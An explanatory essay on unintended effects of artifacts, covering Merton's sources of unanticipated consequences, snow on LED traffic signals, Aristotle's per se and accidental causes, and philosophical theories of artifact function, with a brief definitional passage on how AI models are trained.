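# Unintended effects of artifacts: design, function, emergence and the case of AI

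## What does it mean for an artifact to have effects its designer did not intend?

An artifact is a thing that people make or modify on purpose, such as a knife, a bridge or a computer program. Artifacts mostly do what their designers want, but they also have other effects. A refrigerator keeps milk cold, for example, and also warms the kitchen. Philosophers since Aristotle have asked which of a thing's effects come from what it is and which are incidental. Engineers face the same question whenever a machine behaves in a way nobody planned, and it has recently come up for artificial intelligence (AI) too.

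### The terms

Philosophers commonly define artifacts as objects made intentionally to accomplish a purpose, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Artifact*. This excludes wood shavings, which the carver does not set out to make; a stick thrown for a dog, which nobody has modified; and paper torn up for no reason, which has no purpose. Other cases are less clear. People walking to a vegetable garden can wear a path without meaning to, and it may look exactly like one made deliberately. The anthropologist Dan Sperber concludes from such cases that "artifact" has no useful definition as a theoretical term. But refrigerators and traffic lights are clearly artifacts, and clear cases are enough for discussing unintended effects. An unintended effect comes from an object that somebody meant to make, which distinguishes it from an unintended object such as a wood shaving.

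The designer is whoever decides what the artifact will be like. This is rarely one person. A standards committee, a manufacturer and a city engineer may each decide part of a traffic signal's design. An effect is any difference the artifact makes to its surroundings or users, including the difference between having it and having what it replaced. An artifact's function is what it is for, which depends on the history of its kind according to some theories, and on what it now contributes to a larger system according to others.

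A tendency is a disposition to behave in a certain way under the right conditions. A wine glass is fragile even while it stands on a shelf. A tendency is built in if it follows from the artifact's constitution and appears across a range of conditions that one can state. An effect is accidental if it depends on a coincidence of circumstances rather than on what the artifact is. This contrast goes back to Aristotle's distinction between per se and accidental causes.

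Constitution has two sides. Material constitution is what an artifact consists of, with the properties those materials have anyway, and formal constitution is the arrangement and organisation of its parts. A wooden drawer swells in damp weather because it is wood. It sticks because the joiner also left very little room around it. (Metaphysicians use "material constitution" for a different problem, whether a cookie and the lump of dough it consists of are one thing or two. The plainer sense is the one that matters for drawers.)

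### Intention and foresight

An intended effect is one the designer aims at. A rough test is whether the designer would count the product a failure without it. A refrigerator that didn't keep milk cold would be a failure. Refrigerators also warm the kitchen, which their engineers know and put up with, but they would be delighted with one that somehow didn't. The warming is therefore foreseen but not intended.

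Designers miss other effects that they could have foreseen with some thought. Older refrigerators had latches that opened only from the outside, and children climbed into discarded ones and suffocated. Seeing that danger required no new science. The US Congress responded in 1956 with a law requiring new refrigerators to open from the inside. By contrast, a designer in 1930 had almost no way to foresee the effect of refrigerator coolants on the ozone layer. Manufacturers adopted chlorofluorocarbons around that time as a safe alternative to toxic gases, and the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland did not work out until 1974 that these compounds could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere.

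An unintended effect is one the designer did not aim at, so the warm kitchen, the latch and the ozone all count. Whether an effect was foreseeable depends on what someone knew at the time and how hard one thinks they should have looked.

### Merton's five sources

Why do people fail to see such effects coming? The American sociologist Robert K. Merton gave the classic answer in a 1936 paper, "The Unanticipated Consequences of Purposive Social Action". His subject was unanticipated consequences, so an effect like the warm kitchen falls outside it. He named five sources:

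- Ignorance: people act without enough knowledge to predict the result, sometimes because nobody has that knowledge.
- Error: they misjudge the situation, often by assuming that what worked before will work again.
- Immediate interest: they want the intended result so badly that they do not consider the others.
- Basic values: they act because a value demands it and do not ask what will follow. Merton's example was the Protestant ethic, in which hard work and thrift produced the wealth that then wore away the austerity.
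- Self-defeating prediction: a public forecast changes what people do. Marx predicted growing misery for workers, and socialist preaching helped to spread the labour organisations that slowed it.

Mica (2015), in *The "Merton Classification" in Sociology of the Unintended and Unexpected*, describes these as cognitive limits on anticipating consequences. She also separately lists complexity, which is at least partly a feature of the situation. Merton's own five all concern what people know, want, value or hear.

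That suits Merton's question, which was why somebody failed to foresee an effect, but it does not explain why the effect occurs. A designer with perfect foresight would know that the refrigerator will heat the room. She might then build something else, but if she built the refrigerator, it would still heat the room. So the object may be a further source of unintended effects, in a different sense from Merton's.

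### Traffic signals and snow

Incandescent traffic signals turned most of their electricity into heat. Morita, Nakayasu and Munezawa (2002), in *LED Traffic Signals in Snowy Areas*, compared them with signals that use light-emitting diodes (LEDs). The bulbs drew 60 to 70 watts and the LED signals 12 to 16. In still air, the bulb warmed its lens to 15–20 °C above the outside temperature, while the LED warmed its lens to about 5 °C above. The bulb was meant to give light, but its heat also melted snow off the lens, an effect that probably few people thought much about until LEDs replaced the bulbs.

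American cities switched their traffic lights to LEDs to save money. *Energy-efficient traffic lights can't melt snow* (Associated Press, December 2009) put the energy saving at 90 per cent, and Wisconsin alone was saving about $750,000 a year. But the new lights did not melt snow as the old ones had, so it stuck to the lenses. Officials blamed the problem for dozens of accidents and at least one death, in Oswego, Illinois, where a driver who had not realised that snow was hiding the stoplight hit a woman turning left on green. One storm in December 2009 affected all 107 signalised intersections in Green Bay, Wisconsin. *Traffic Signal LED Module Specification Workshop and Informational Report for Snow Conditions* (Noyce, 2014), a report for the US Federal Highway Administration, lists the lost melting among the "unintended consequences" of the change.

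Some people foresaw that snow would cover LED signals, but others may not have. By 2002, Morita, who worked for the Hokkaido police, and his co-authors, who worked for a signal manufacturer, had described the problem and tested plates to keep the snow off. The American specification for LED signals came out three years later. Noyce notes that it dealt with dust and blowing rain but did not require keeping snow off the lens. Its writers either missed a foreseeable effect or knew of it and left it out.

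The laboratory results are less clear-cut than the newspaper version. Morita and colleagues blew artificial snow at bulb and LED signals in a cold chamber for an hour. Hardly any stuck to either in winds of 2 metres per second or less, but at 4.5 metres per second and above it covered nearly the whole lens of both. The bulb signal gathered more snow, 429 grams against 298 in the strongest wind at −10 °C, because snow began building up on a ledge below its lens. The main difference was lens temperature, which in every test was 5 °C or higher on the bulb signal and −4 °C or lower on the LED. The snow on the warm lens already showed signs of slipping. Morita and colleagues concluded that it would come off soon after the storm passed, and presumed that snow on the LED signal would stay much longer because the LED produced little heat. Noyce also records snow partly covering incandescent lenses,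 though they tended to clear once lit.

The lens of an LED traffic signal stays cold because the signal starts with far less power than a bulb and too little of its heat travels forward to the lens. *Self-de-icing LED Signal* (Cai, Schrock and Fitzsimmons, 2022) puts the share of an LED signal's energy that turns into heat at 70–80 per cent. If that is right, the Utah Department of Transportation's *Innovating Winter Driving Safety with Signal Heat Tape* (2024) is wrong to claim that almost all of the energy leaves as visible light. The prototype described in the 2022 paper spreads 96 LEDs over a heat-conducting plate close behind the lens, with insulation at the back, so that the heat goes where the snow is. This design keeps the diodes and changes their arrangement, so a good part of the problem lies in the signal's formal constitution. The arrangement does not account for all of it, since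 the prototypes also run at about twice their warm-weather power once the air cools to 4 °C.

Noyce looked for the weather conditions in which LED signals stay covered with snow. He gathered weather records for 12 storms that had blocked the signals. In every one, the temperature was between 30 and 32 °F (about −1 to 0 °C) and the sustained wind was at least 10 miles per hour. Because he had chosen storms that caused trouble, these records alone don't show how often similar weather leaves signals clear. But he also compared storms that did and did not cover the lenses at three sites, and temperature and wind speed were again among the significant predictors. The meteorologists he consulted thought exact forecasts impractical, but one can still identify in advance a range of conditions, wet snow with wind, that may block the signals.

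LED traffic signals may be no more dangerous than incandescent ones where snow is rare. Srinivasan, Carter, Smith and colleagues (2013), in *Safety Evaluation of Converting Traffic Signals from Incandescent to Light-Emitting Diodes*, studied 282 intersections in Charlotte, North Carolina, and found no significant change in total crashes after the switch to LEDs. Two earlier studies had reported increases of 71 and 47 per cent, but each covered only eight converted intersections, and Srinivasan and colleagues advise caution about both. Charlotte has mild winters, so its figures don't test the snow problem, but they are evidence against the idea that LED signals are more dangerous everywhere.

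The collisions also depend on weather and timing. Wind direction largely determines which lenses the snow covers, and according to Caltrans, California's transport department, that is often only one or two approaches to an intersection. Drivers on the other roads still see a green light and trust it. A crash then happens only if two cars arrive at the wrong moment. So the cold lens results from the lamp, the snow cover from the lamp and a certain kind of weather, and the crash in Oswego from both of these plus a coincidence. Each collision is a matter of bad luck, but a highway department can still expect some collisions of this kind over many winters.

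### Two distinctions in one table

Whether the designer intended an effect is a separate question from whether the effect follows from what the artifact is. A refrigerator can have effects that fit each of the four combinations of answers.

| | Built-in | Accidental |
|---|---|---|
| **Intended** | It keeps the milk at 4 °C. | The thermostat has stuck and the motor never stops, but during a heatwave this happens to keep the milk at 4 °C. |
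| **Unintended** | It warms the kitchen. | The motor starts just as the doorbell rings, and the owner misses a parcel. |

The lower left cell, for effects that are unintended but not coincidental, is easy to miss in ordinary speech because "by accident" can mean either "not on purpose" or "by coincidence". Nobody wants a refrigerator to warm the kitchen, but it has to, because it cools food by moving heat into the room. The cold lens of the LED signal belongs in the same cell, and the Oswego collision belongs in the cell to its right. The upper right cell, for intended effects that come about by coincidence, looks odd but also has real examples. The Associated Press reported that Minnesota road crews on their way to clear a blocked signal often found that the wind had already cleared it, so drivers could see the light as its designers intended.

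The two distinctions also require different evidence. Placing an effect in a row requires finding out what people were aiming at, from specifications, memos or interviews. Placing it in a column requires varying the conditions and observing the object, as Morita and colleagues did in their cold chamber. Merton's five sources help explain how an effect can sit in the lower row without anyone noticing, but they don't determine its column. Some cases will fall near the line between columns, because the range of conditions under which an effect occurs can narrow gradually until it looks like a coincidence.

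### How engineers make an AI model

AI systems are artifacts too, though engineers make them in an unusual way. Engineers write a model's architecture, which is the layout of its calculations, but they don't choose its weights, the many numbers (often billions) that determine what those calculations produce. The architecture and the learned weights together make up a trained system's formal constitution. Training is an automatic procedure that repeatedly adjusts the weights to increase or reduce some quantity, called the training objective, such as the model's error in predicting the next word of a text. Some training aims to increase reward, a numerical score for what the system does. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions towards a goal, for instance by running programs or sending messages.

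## How did Aristotle separate what a thing does of itself from what it does by accident?

Much of the contrast between built-in and accidental effects comes from the second book of Aristotle's *Physics*, written in the fourth century BC. The book is mainly about natural things, such as animals, plants and the elements, but Aristotle often explains them by comparing them with products of craft, such as beds, coats, houses and saws.

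### Beds, coats and buried wood

Aristotle begins by distinguishing things that exist by nature from things that people make. Animals, plants and the elements (earth, air, fire and water) exist by nature, and each has a source of movement and rest inside it. Plants grow, stones fall and fire rises without anyone making them do so. A bed or a coat has such a source only insofar as it consists of earth, stone or some mixture, because materials keep their own tendencies. A bed pushed out of a window falls because it is heavy, just as a pile of firewood would.

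A source of change can also be inside a thing by accident, rather than because of what the thing is. Aristotle's example is a doctor who cures himself. The cure comes from inside the patient, but only because he happens to be a doctor. Papandreou (2023), in *Aristotle's Building Blocks in the Physics*, borrows another scholar's example, the Trojan horse, which would count as a natural thing if having its movers inside it were enough. Aristotle also knew of mechanical puppets that moved by themselves. Papandreou classes such machines as artifacts because their builders gave them the ability to move.

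The best-known example in the chapter comes from Antiphon, an earlier Greek thinker, who said that if you buried a bed and the rotting wood sent up a shoot, the shoot would be wood and not a bed. He concluded that the object is really wood, and that the bed shape is an incidental arrangement of it. Aristotle accepts the observation but argues that a thing is its form more than its matter, since nobody calls a heap of timber a bed just because it could become one. He adds that humans come from humans, which suggests that in living things the form is the nature. This reply works better for people than for beds, because beds don't come from beds, and Aristotle never claims that a bed's shape makes it do anything by itself.

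Materials are one source of effects that a craftsman did not intend. A wooden drawer swells in damp weather because it is made of wood, and the same wood would also swell if the joiner had made it into a shelf.

### Proper and accidental causes

The third chapter sets out Aristotle's four kinds of cause, which for a statue are the bronze, the shape, the sculptor and the purpose. Within each kind, Aristotle also distinguishes per se causes (translators also write "proper") from accidental ones. If Polyclitus made the statue, Aristotle says that its per se cause is the sculptor. Polyclitus is an accidental cause, because the sculptor happened to be Polyclitus. We could also say that a man, a pale man or a musical man made the statue. All these descriptions fit the same person, but only "sculptor" identifies what about him produced a statue.

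Aristotle advises looking for the most precise cause. A man builds because he is a builder, and a builder builds by his skill in building. A per se cause is therefore definite, whereas accidental causes are unlimited, because a person or object has countless attributes, any of which may be present when the work happens.

Effects can be accidental in the same way. In the *Metaphysics*, his work on being in general, Aristotle remarks that a house may please some people, harm others and benefit still others, but that the art of building produces only the house, not these effects. This passing remark about a harmful house is probably the closest Aristotle comes to the modern idea of an artifact with unintended effects.

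### Chance at the market

Some of Aristotle's predecessors denied that anything happens by chance. If a man goes to the market and runs into somebody he had wanted to find, they said, the meeting has a cause, because he went there to buy something.

Aristotle gives a similar case, in which a man is collecting contributions for a feast. The man goes somewhere for another reason, meets someone who owes him money, and collects it. He would have gone there to collect the money if he had known he would meet the debtor. But he does not usually go there to collect debts, and he wasn't trying to this time, so Aristotle says he got his money by luck. He could have gone for any of a great many other reasons, such as to visit someone, to avoid someone, or to watch a show. Each would have led to the money equally well, and none had anything to do with money. Aristotle thinks this is why luck seems mysterious,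 and why people can say, with some justice, that nothing happens by luck.

Aristotle applies luck only to beings that can choose. For animals and objects he uses a wider term, usually translated as "spontaneity". His examples include a horse that escapes danger because it happens to come back, a tripod that falls and lands on its feet so that somebody can sit on it, and a falling stone that hits a man. The stone is the most useful example for thinking about artifacts, because it fell as stones do but hit the man only because he was standing there. Similarly, the LED traffic signal in Oswego had a cold lens because of how LED signals work, but the collision also required two cars to arrive at the wrong moment.

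For Aristotle, both luck and spontaneity concern results that someone might have aimed at. He notes that it would be absurd for a man to say he had bathed in vain because there was no eclipse, since nobody bathes to bring on an eclipse. But if a falling stone injures someone, the injury counts as spontaneous, because an enemy could have thrown the stone to cause it.

He also gives a rough test, which is that what happens always or usually does not happen by chance. People in Greece consider frequent rain a coincidence in summer but not in winter. A frequent effect is unlikely to be a coincidence, but a rare effect may still follow from what the thing is, if the conditions that bring it out are rare.

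In the *Metaphysics* Aristotle asks why health can come about by chance and a house cannot. Papandreou explains Aristotle's answer in terms of what the materials can do unaided. Warmth in a body can bring about health without a doctor. Stones can also move by themselves, but only downwards, and falling cannot turn them into a house. On this account a coincidence can still produce something useful, provided the thing produced is simple. An earthquake might drop enough stones into a river to make a kind of dam. Ancient commentators replaced the tripod in Aristotle's example with a stone that had worn smooth as it fell, and Papandreou argues that Aristotle would have accepted such a stone as a real seat, although nobody made it.

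### Does an accidental cause do anything?

Most scholars take Aristotle to mean that an accidental cause is a real cause under an unhelpful description. If the sculptor wears a beret, then the man in the beret made the statue, but that description doesn't explain why the statue exists. Huismann (2016), in *Aristotle on Accidental Causation*, argues instead that accidental causes, as Aristotle understands them, cause nothing.

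Huismann compares an accidental cause to a forged banknote. A red book is a book that is also red, but a forged banknote isn't a banknote at all. Similarly, according to Huismann, an "accidental cause" is something that goes along with a cause and is not itself a cause. Only the sculptor, as sculptor, made the statue, and being Polyclitus went along with being a sculptor.

Huismann relies heavily on the passage about houses, where Aristotle says that the builder's art produces none of a house's further effects, though he could have said that it produces some of them. Huismann also cites the remark in the *Physics* that luck is, strictly, the cause of nothing. Aristotle illustrates it with a builder who happens to play the flute, since the flute-player is a cause of the house only by accident. In a third passage, a confectioner makes a sweet to give pleasure and happens to improve somebody's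 health. Aristotle says that the confectioner produces health in a way, but not strictly speaking.

One objection is that "in a way" and "strictly" leave room for a looser sense in which accidental causes do cause things. Huismann replies that the looser statements are true because the accidental item accompanies a cause. On his view, it is correct to call Polyclitus an accidental cause of the statue, but one cannot infer that he is a cause of it. He defends the same view in a later chapter, *The Nature of Accidental Causation* (2024). By contrast, *Aristotle on the Indetermination of Accidental Causes and Chance* (2018) treats "per se" and "accidental" as second-order terms, which classify ways of being a cause. Accidental causation then seems to be one kind of causation.

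On Huismann's reading, something can be inert with respect to one effect and still cause another. A builder's pale skin contributes nothing to the house, but it causes people to see something pale. So if the house harms its owner and the art of building did not cause the harm, something else about the house or its surroundings did, perhaps a low beam over the stairs.

Huismann thinks Aristotle was committed to what philosophers now call commensurateness, the requirement that a cause be both necessary and sufficient for its effect. A cause must therefore be described at the right level of detail. Suppose a bull charges at a man in a burgundy shirt, and would also have charged at scarlet but not at green. The cause is that the shirt was red, since "burgundy" is too specific and "coloured" is too general. (Real bulls are thought to respond mainly to movement.) For the snow-covered traffic signals,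 "the lens was too cold to melt wet snow" comes closer to the cause than "the signal used LEDs", which is wrong because a designer can keep the LEDs and carry more of their heat to the lens.

The dispute also affects what we can say about makers. If the usual reading is right, the builder caused the owner's injury, although "builder" poorly describes the cause. If Huismann is right, the builder, as builder, did not cause it. Neither reading settles who is to blame, because the builder may have been careless, and carelessness could be the per se cause of a low beam.

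Aristotle also uses "accidental" in a second sense, for features that a thing always has but that are not part of what it is to be that thing. For example, the angles of every triangle add up to two right angles, but this is not part of what it is to be a triangle. Huismann cites the triangle as evidence for his view but then mostly sets these necessary accidents aside. They are more like the side effects of artifacts than the flute-playing builder is. Every working refrigerator warms the kitchen, though this is not part of what it is to be a refrigerator. A tendency can therefore be built in and still be accidental in this second sense.

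### Why a saw has to be iron

In the last chapter of the book, Aristotle asks what it means for something to be necessary. A wall needs its stones, he says, but it exists in order to shelter and protect something. Some people explain things by what their materials must do, which he compares to saying that a wall has stones at the bottom and wood at the top because heavy things sink and light things rise.

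Aristotle prefers to start from a thing's purpose. A saw is for sawing, which is a certain kind of dividing. Dividing wood in that way takes teeth of a certain kind, and only iron will make such teeth, so if there is to be a saw, there must be iron. Aristotle calls this hypothetical necessity because it depends on an "if". A lump of iron, however, does not have to become a saw. He contrasts this with geometry, where the nature of a straight line makes it necessary that a triangle's angles equal two right angles. Geometry reasons from the starting point to the result, while a craftsman works back from the result to what he needs.

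Aristotle doesn't spell it out, but it follows from this and the first chapter that when an end requires a material, the maker also gets whatever else that material does. The smith chooses iron because it is hard, but iron is also heavy and it rusts, and he cannot have the hardness without the rest.

Aristotle overstated a saw's need for iron. Egyptian carpenters had sawn wood with copper blades many centuries before him, though copper is softer and wears faster. What a purpose requires depends on which materials people have and how well they want the job done. The form of his argument is still sound, but how far we can trust a claim that a side effect is unavoidable depends on how thoroughly people have looked for alternatives.

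### Bile and blue eyes

A reader of the *Physics* alone could conclude that every regular effect has a purpose. In Book II, chapter 8, Aristotle considers an opponent who says that rain falls of necessity, not to make the corn grow. The opponent suggests that front teeth may likewise come up sharp and back teeth broad of necessity, and that their usefulness is a coincidence. Aristotle replies that teeth come up this way always or nearly always, and coincidences are not so regular, so teeth must be for something. His argument assumes that coincidence and purpose are the only possibilities.

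Aristotle's biological works allow for a third kind of effect, which is regular and can be explained but serves no purpose. In *Parts of Animals* IV.2 he argues that bile, the bitter fluid that the liver produces, is a residue that serves no end, and he notes in support that horses and deer have no gall bladder. Nature sometimes puts residues to use, he says, but one should not look for a purpose in every case, because some things exist for a purpose and others follow necessarily from what those things are. He was wrong about bile, which helps to digest fat, but the category does not depend on that example.

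*Generation of Animals* V.1 treats eye colour in a similar way. An eye is for seeing, but its blue colour is not for anything unless that colour is a regular mark of the species. Aristotle explains the colour by the material and the process that formed the eye. He thought eyes with a lot of fluid look dark and eyes with little look blue, much as deep water looks darker than shallow water. Unlike bile, which occurs throughout a species, eye colour differs from one person to the next, so a trait can follow from how one particular thing formed even if others of its kind lack it.

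Craft also has residues. Papandreou cites sawdust, which she says is not an artifact in the strict sense because no artisan intends to make it. Yet it appears whenever a carpenter saws.

### Is a saw more than iron with teeth?

If a bed changes only as wood, perhaps nothing follows from its being a bed. Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle thought artifacts had forms of their own. Papandreou describes the main views in a later chapter of her book, *Artefacts as Hylomorphic Compounds* (2023). Kosman and Morel hold that an artifact's form is an accidental attribute of its material, so that a statue is bronze that happens to have a certain shape, as Socrates happens to be pale. Shields holds that artifacts are heaps of matter. Papandreou disagrees with all three and argues that artifacts are hylomorphic compounds, meaning that they have both matter and form.

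Papandreou's main argument concerns how artifacts come into existence. When Socrates learns music, he changes but no new thing appears, whereas a builder who puts up a house makes a new thing. Aristotle lists statues and houses among things that come to be in this full sense, and he says elsewhere that it would be absurd to describe a new house as something altered. For Papandreou, the material itself has to change, as it does when a joiner glues boards into a box. Eating a cucumber in the morning does not create a new object called a breakfast, and putting a stone on some papers does not create a paperweight.

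She also points to a habit of speech that Aristotle took seriously. Greek speakers described a statue with the adjective "brazen" rather than the noun "bronze", and they called a box "wooden". Using a noun for the thing and only an adjective for its matter suggests that the thing is more than its matter. A third argument is that the form in the finished object is the same as the form the craftsman had in mind.

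The argument from coming-to-be seems the strongest of these, because a house does seem to begin to exist in a way that a suntanned Socrates does not. The others seem weaker, since grammar may reflect what people find convenient to say, and a shape that a craftsman has thought about could still be an accidental attribute of the bronze. Papandreou does not claim that artifacts are substances in Aristotle's full sense, or that their forms give them an inner source of movement, so her view is compatible with the chapter about the bed. *Aristotle's ontology of artefacts* (2024), a review of her book in the Bryn Mawr Classical Review, says that the book challenges a widespread assumption that Aristotle used artifacts mainly as examples and analogies.

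If she is right, some effects belong to a saw as a saw. Its form includes a row of teeth, which tear out fibres and produce sawdust. If Kosman and Morel are right, there is, strictly speaking, only some iron that happens to have teeth, and the sawdust results from the teeth but not from what the iron is.

The two sides disagree about whether the effect belongs to the saw or to the iron insofar as it has teeth. This matters less than one might expect, because on both views the arrangement produces the sawdust, and an engineer who wants less of it has to change the teeth. Even if the teeth are an accident of the iron, they could still be the per se cause of the sawdust, just as, in Huismann's example, a builder's paleness is an accident of the builder but still the per se cause of people's seeing something pale.

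### Four ways for a saw to misbehave

These texts allow for four sources of unintended effects, and a saw can illustrate all of them. One is the matter a thing is made of. A saw left in the rain rusts, as an anchor or a nail does, because it is iron. The remedy is to protect or replace the metal. A stainless steel saw still cuts wood but hardly rusts.

Another source of side effects is what the end requires. Every saw makes sawdust, whatever its metal, because its teeth cut by removing a narrow strip of wood. Teeth hard and sharp enough to cut oak will also cut through a finger. A better alloy would solve neither problem, and a carpenter who wants no dust has to split the wood with an axe instead. If Aristotle had been right that a saw must be made of ordinary iron, rust would belong here too. Finding a new material can therefore move an effect from this source to the first.

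The craftsman's own choices are a third source. A saw handle with square edges gives the carpenter blisters, though neither the metal nor the job of sawing requires square edges. Aristotle would probably have called the handle a mistake in the craft. He recognizes such mistakes, and mentions a doctor who pours out the wrong dose.

The fourth source is coincidence. A saw slides off the bench and hits an apprentice just as he bends to pick up a nail. The saw falls because it is heavy, as Aristotle's stone did, and the apprentice is under it because he dropped the nail. A hammer in the same place would also have hit him.

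## Can an artifact have a function that nobody intended?

Aristotle took it for granted that a saw is for sawing, and most people would explain this by saying that somebody made it to saw with. Philosophers of biology cannot explain the functions of organs this way. As Preston points out in *The Case of the Recalcitrant Prototype*, if no god designed the organs of the body, then nobody intended them to do anything, so their functions must come from something else. If artifacts can also get functions from something other than intentions, then an effect that the designer never aimed at could be part of what the artifact is for.

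Most languages name many artifacts by their functions (Houkes and Vermaas 2009, *Produced to Use*), as English does with "screwdriver" and "paperclip". Not every artifact needs a function. Juvshik argues in *Function Essentialism about Artifacts* that an artist can make a work that is meant to be useless. But household objects nearly always have a function, and philosophers disagree about where it comes from.

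Four cases show how their theories differ. Three come from the metaphysician Kathrin Koslicki. In the first, Alexander Graham Bell reportedly meant the telephone as an aid for people who were hard of hearing, but its users wanted it for talking over long distances. In the second, an inventor builds the first can-opener of a new type, and it opens cans no better than a screwdriver would. In the third, people make and wear amulets to ward off evil spirits, which don't exist. The fourth case, a plate under a flowerpot, comes from the philosopher Beth Preston.

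The story about Bell may be historically inaccurate. Koslicki (2023), in *Artifacts and the Limits of Agentive Authority*, takes it from two other philosophers, who suggest that it is accurate. But Bell's 1876 patent covers sending vocal sounds by telegraph, so he may have intended to communicate over a distance from early on. The arguments only require that an inventor could have been in the position the story describes.

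### Functions from intentions

In 1991, Karen Neander contrasted artifacts with the parts of animals. Natural selection gave wings their function over a very long time, but a designer gives an artifact its function at once, just by choosing it for an effect she believes or hopes it will have. Users can do this too. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, somebody who hammers in a nail with the heel of her shoe immediately gives the heel that function.

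John Searle holds a similar view and adds what he calls status functions, such as being money. A hammer has to be hard, but money has taken forms from gold ingots to bitcoin. These things are money because people collectively accept them as money, and their physical make-up has little to do with it.

Lynne Rudder Baker's theory covers only technical artifacts, which people make to achieve some practical goal. In her view, the proper function of such an artifact is the purpose intended by its "authors", the people who design or produce it. The artifact has that function essentially, even if it can't perform it.

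On Amie Thomasson's theory of what makes an artifact the kind of thing it is, something is a chair only if it results from a largely successful intention to make a chair. The maker must have a substantive idea of what chairs are like, this idea must largely match that of earlier makers, and she must try to realise it by giving the object the features that matter for chairs. The features that matter for a kind of artifact may concern function, but also structure, looks or how people should treat the thing. For example, sponges and paper towels both wipe up spills, but people normally rinse a sponge and throw a paper towel away.

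An inventor has no earlier makers to match, so Thomasson holds that the inventor decides which features matter. Thomasson compares the inventor to a parent naming a child, who can't be wrong about the child's name. The inventor may fail to build what she had in mind, but she can't be wrong about what would count as success.

Theories of this type easily explain why the failed can-opener is for opening cans, since somebody built it to do that. The plate used to catch water is harder to explain. If a user's intention is enough, as Neander thinks, the plate is as much for catching water as for holding food, and it becomes hard to distinguish a thing's function from any use someone makes of it. If only the makers' intentions count, as Baker thinks, the plate is for holding food, but Bell's telephone is a hearing aid, no matter how many people use it to call each other.

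### Functions from history

Ruth Millikan's 1984 theory of function applies to both organs and artifacts. An effect is a thing's "direct proper function" if the thing is a copy of earlier things that were reproduced because they had that effect. Cars are for transport because earlier cars carried people and manufacturers made more of them for that reason. A car that has never started is still for transport, because its function depends on what earlier cars did.

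A new invention has no predecessors of its own kind, so Millikan adds derived proper functions. A thing has a derived proper function if it comes from something whose own function is to produce things for a purpose. Her example is a chameleon that turns a shade of brown no chameleon has turned before. The mechanism that produced the shade has the function of matching the animal to its surroundings, so the shade is for camouflage even though it has no history. Millikan thinks human intentions have evolved functions too, and that one of them is to produce whatever achieves the intended purpose. The first can-opener is therefore for opening cans even if it doesn't open any.

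Eaton (2020), in *Artifacts and Their Functions*, explains functions by selection history, without appealing to the maker's intentions. One of her two objections to basing functions on intentions is that it would take "magic or something like it" to transfer a goal from the maker's mind into an inanimate object. This seems too quick, because a function could be a relation between an object and a person, as ownership is, and nothing has to pass into a bicycle when someone buys it. Eaton's own account also bases functions on something outside the object, since a selection history is not inside it.

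Her other objection seems much better. She grants that makers are often a reliable guide to what their products are for, but points out that they can be wrong. Edison expected people to use the phonograph for dictation, talking books for the blind and recording the last words of the dying. Music was almost an afterthought for him, but it soon became the phonograph's main use. This case makes the same point as Bell's telephone, with better historical evidence. Accidents also produce useful things, such as Teflon, which came out of a failed attempt to make a new refrigerant.

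Eaton bases her own theory on the breeding of animals. Breeders gave basset hounds long ears because they trap scent near the ground. Few people in the United States hunt with bassets now, but breeders keep the ears long because owners find them charming, so the ears have a new function. Table forks developed in a similar way. The earliest had two widely spaced prongs, which suited carving and serving, and later ones had three or four, which were better for carrying food to the mouth. People kept making the forks that worked well for eating, so eating is their function, even though cooks also whisk eggs with them.

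Unlike dogs, forks don't reproduce themselves and have no genes, as Eaton acknowledges. People have to select them, and people usually select things for reasons, so one could object that she has only moved the intentions from the maker to the buyer. But people can also select a feature without knowing what it does. Suppose that the potters in a village copy whichever pots cracked least in the fire, and that these are the pots with crushed shell in the clay. The potters think of the shell as decoration or as a custom. If pots with shell outlasted the others because the shell prevents cracks, then on a theory like Eaton's the shell's function is to prevent cracks, although nobody intended it to.

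### Functions from present contribution

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what its present capacities contribute to some capacity of the system that contains it. On this account, a part's function doesn't depend on its history or on anyone's intentions. For example, a plate, a pot, soil and a windowsill can form a system that keeps a plant watered and the sill dry. The plate's function in that system is to catch water.

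Eaton objects that Cummins's account cannot distinguish functions from lucky effects, and uses an example from the philosopher Larry Wright. A small nut comes loose in an engine and falls under the adjustment screw of a badly adjusted valve, in just the position that corrects it. The nut now contributes to the running of the engine, but it would be odd to say that this is what the nut is for. A follower of Cummins could consistently accept that the nut has acquired a function and say that the word means only a contribution, but then "function" no longer means what a thing is supposed to do.

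Wybo Houkes and Pieter Vermaas combine intentions, physical capacities and history in their ICE theory, named for intention, causal role and evolution. They define an artifact's function as a capacity that matters to a use plan, a series of actions by which somebody can use the artifact to reach a goal. The designer must intend people to follow the plan and must have good reason to believe it will work, based on knowledge of what the object can physically do. The designer must also pass the plan on to users, who pass it on to others. The "evolution" in the name is mostly this passing on of plans.

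The capacity can be one that the designer only believes the artifact has. A can-opener that fails for an unforeseeable reason can therefore still be for opening cans, if its inventor had good reason to expect it to work. An amulet is harder to account for in this way, because nothing known about beads and string supports the plan of wearing them to ward off spirits.

Preston combines proper functions, from Millikan's theory of direct functions, with system functions, from Cummins. A plate has the proper function of holding food because people have reproduced plates for that. It also has a system function when it catches water under a flowerpot, or when a cook stacks plates on tofu to press the water out. Preston leaves out derived functions, which would bring the maker's intentions back in. She doesn't deny that people have intentions, but she thinks they learn them from the objects around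 them. Somebody can intend to put a plate under a potted plant only in a culture that has both plates and potted plants.

On Preston's account, the failed can-opener has no system function, because it can't open cans in the new way, and no proper function, because nobody has copied it. She accepts this result and says we should stop insisting that new prototypes have proper functions. In her view, a prototype is like a new use of an old object. If it works, it has a system function, and if people then copy it because it works, the copies eventually acquire a proper function.

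This is easier to accept for a single failed gadget than for amulets, which people have made for thousands of years. Preston calls their supposed power a phantom function, meaning that people regularly reproduce a type of artifact for a function that no example has ever been able to perform. Her other examples include feng shui mirrors for deflecting bad energy and vitamin C for preventing colds. Designers once gave racing cars tapered tails because of a false theory of drag, and they dropped the tails when they found the mistake.

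In *Phantom Functions and the Evolutionary Theory of Artefact Proper Function*, Parsons (2019) uses "the evolutionary theory" for the view that an artifact's proper function is the effect that explains why people reproduced earlier examples of it. Phantom functions are a problem for this theory because an effect that never happened can't explain why anything was reproduced. Preston responded in 1998 that users are mistaken about the function. For instance, people buy bug zappers to kill mosquitoes, but the devices actually kill other insects, so on this view killing other insects is their proper function.

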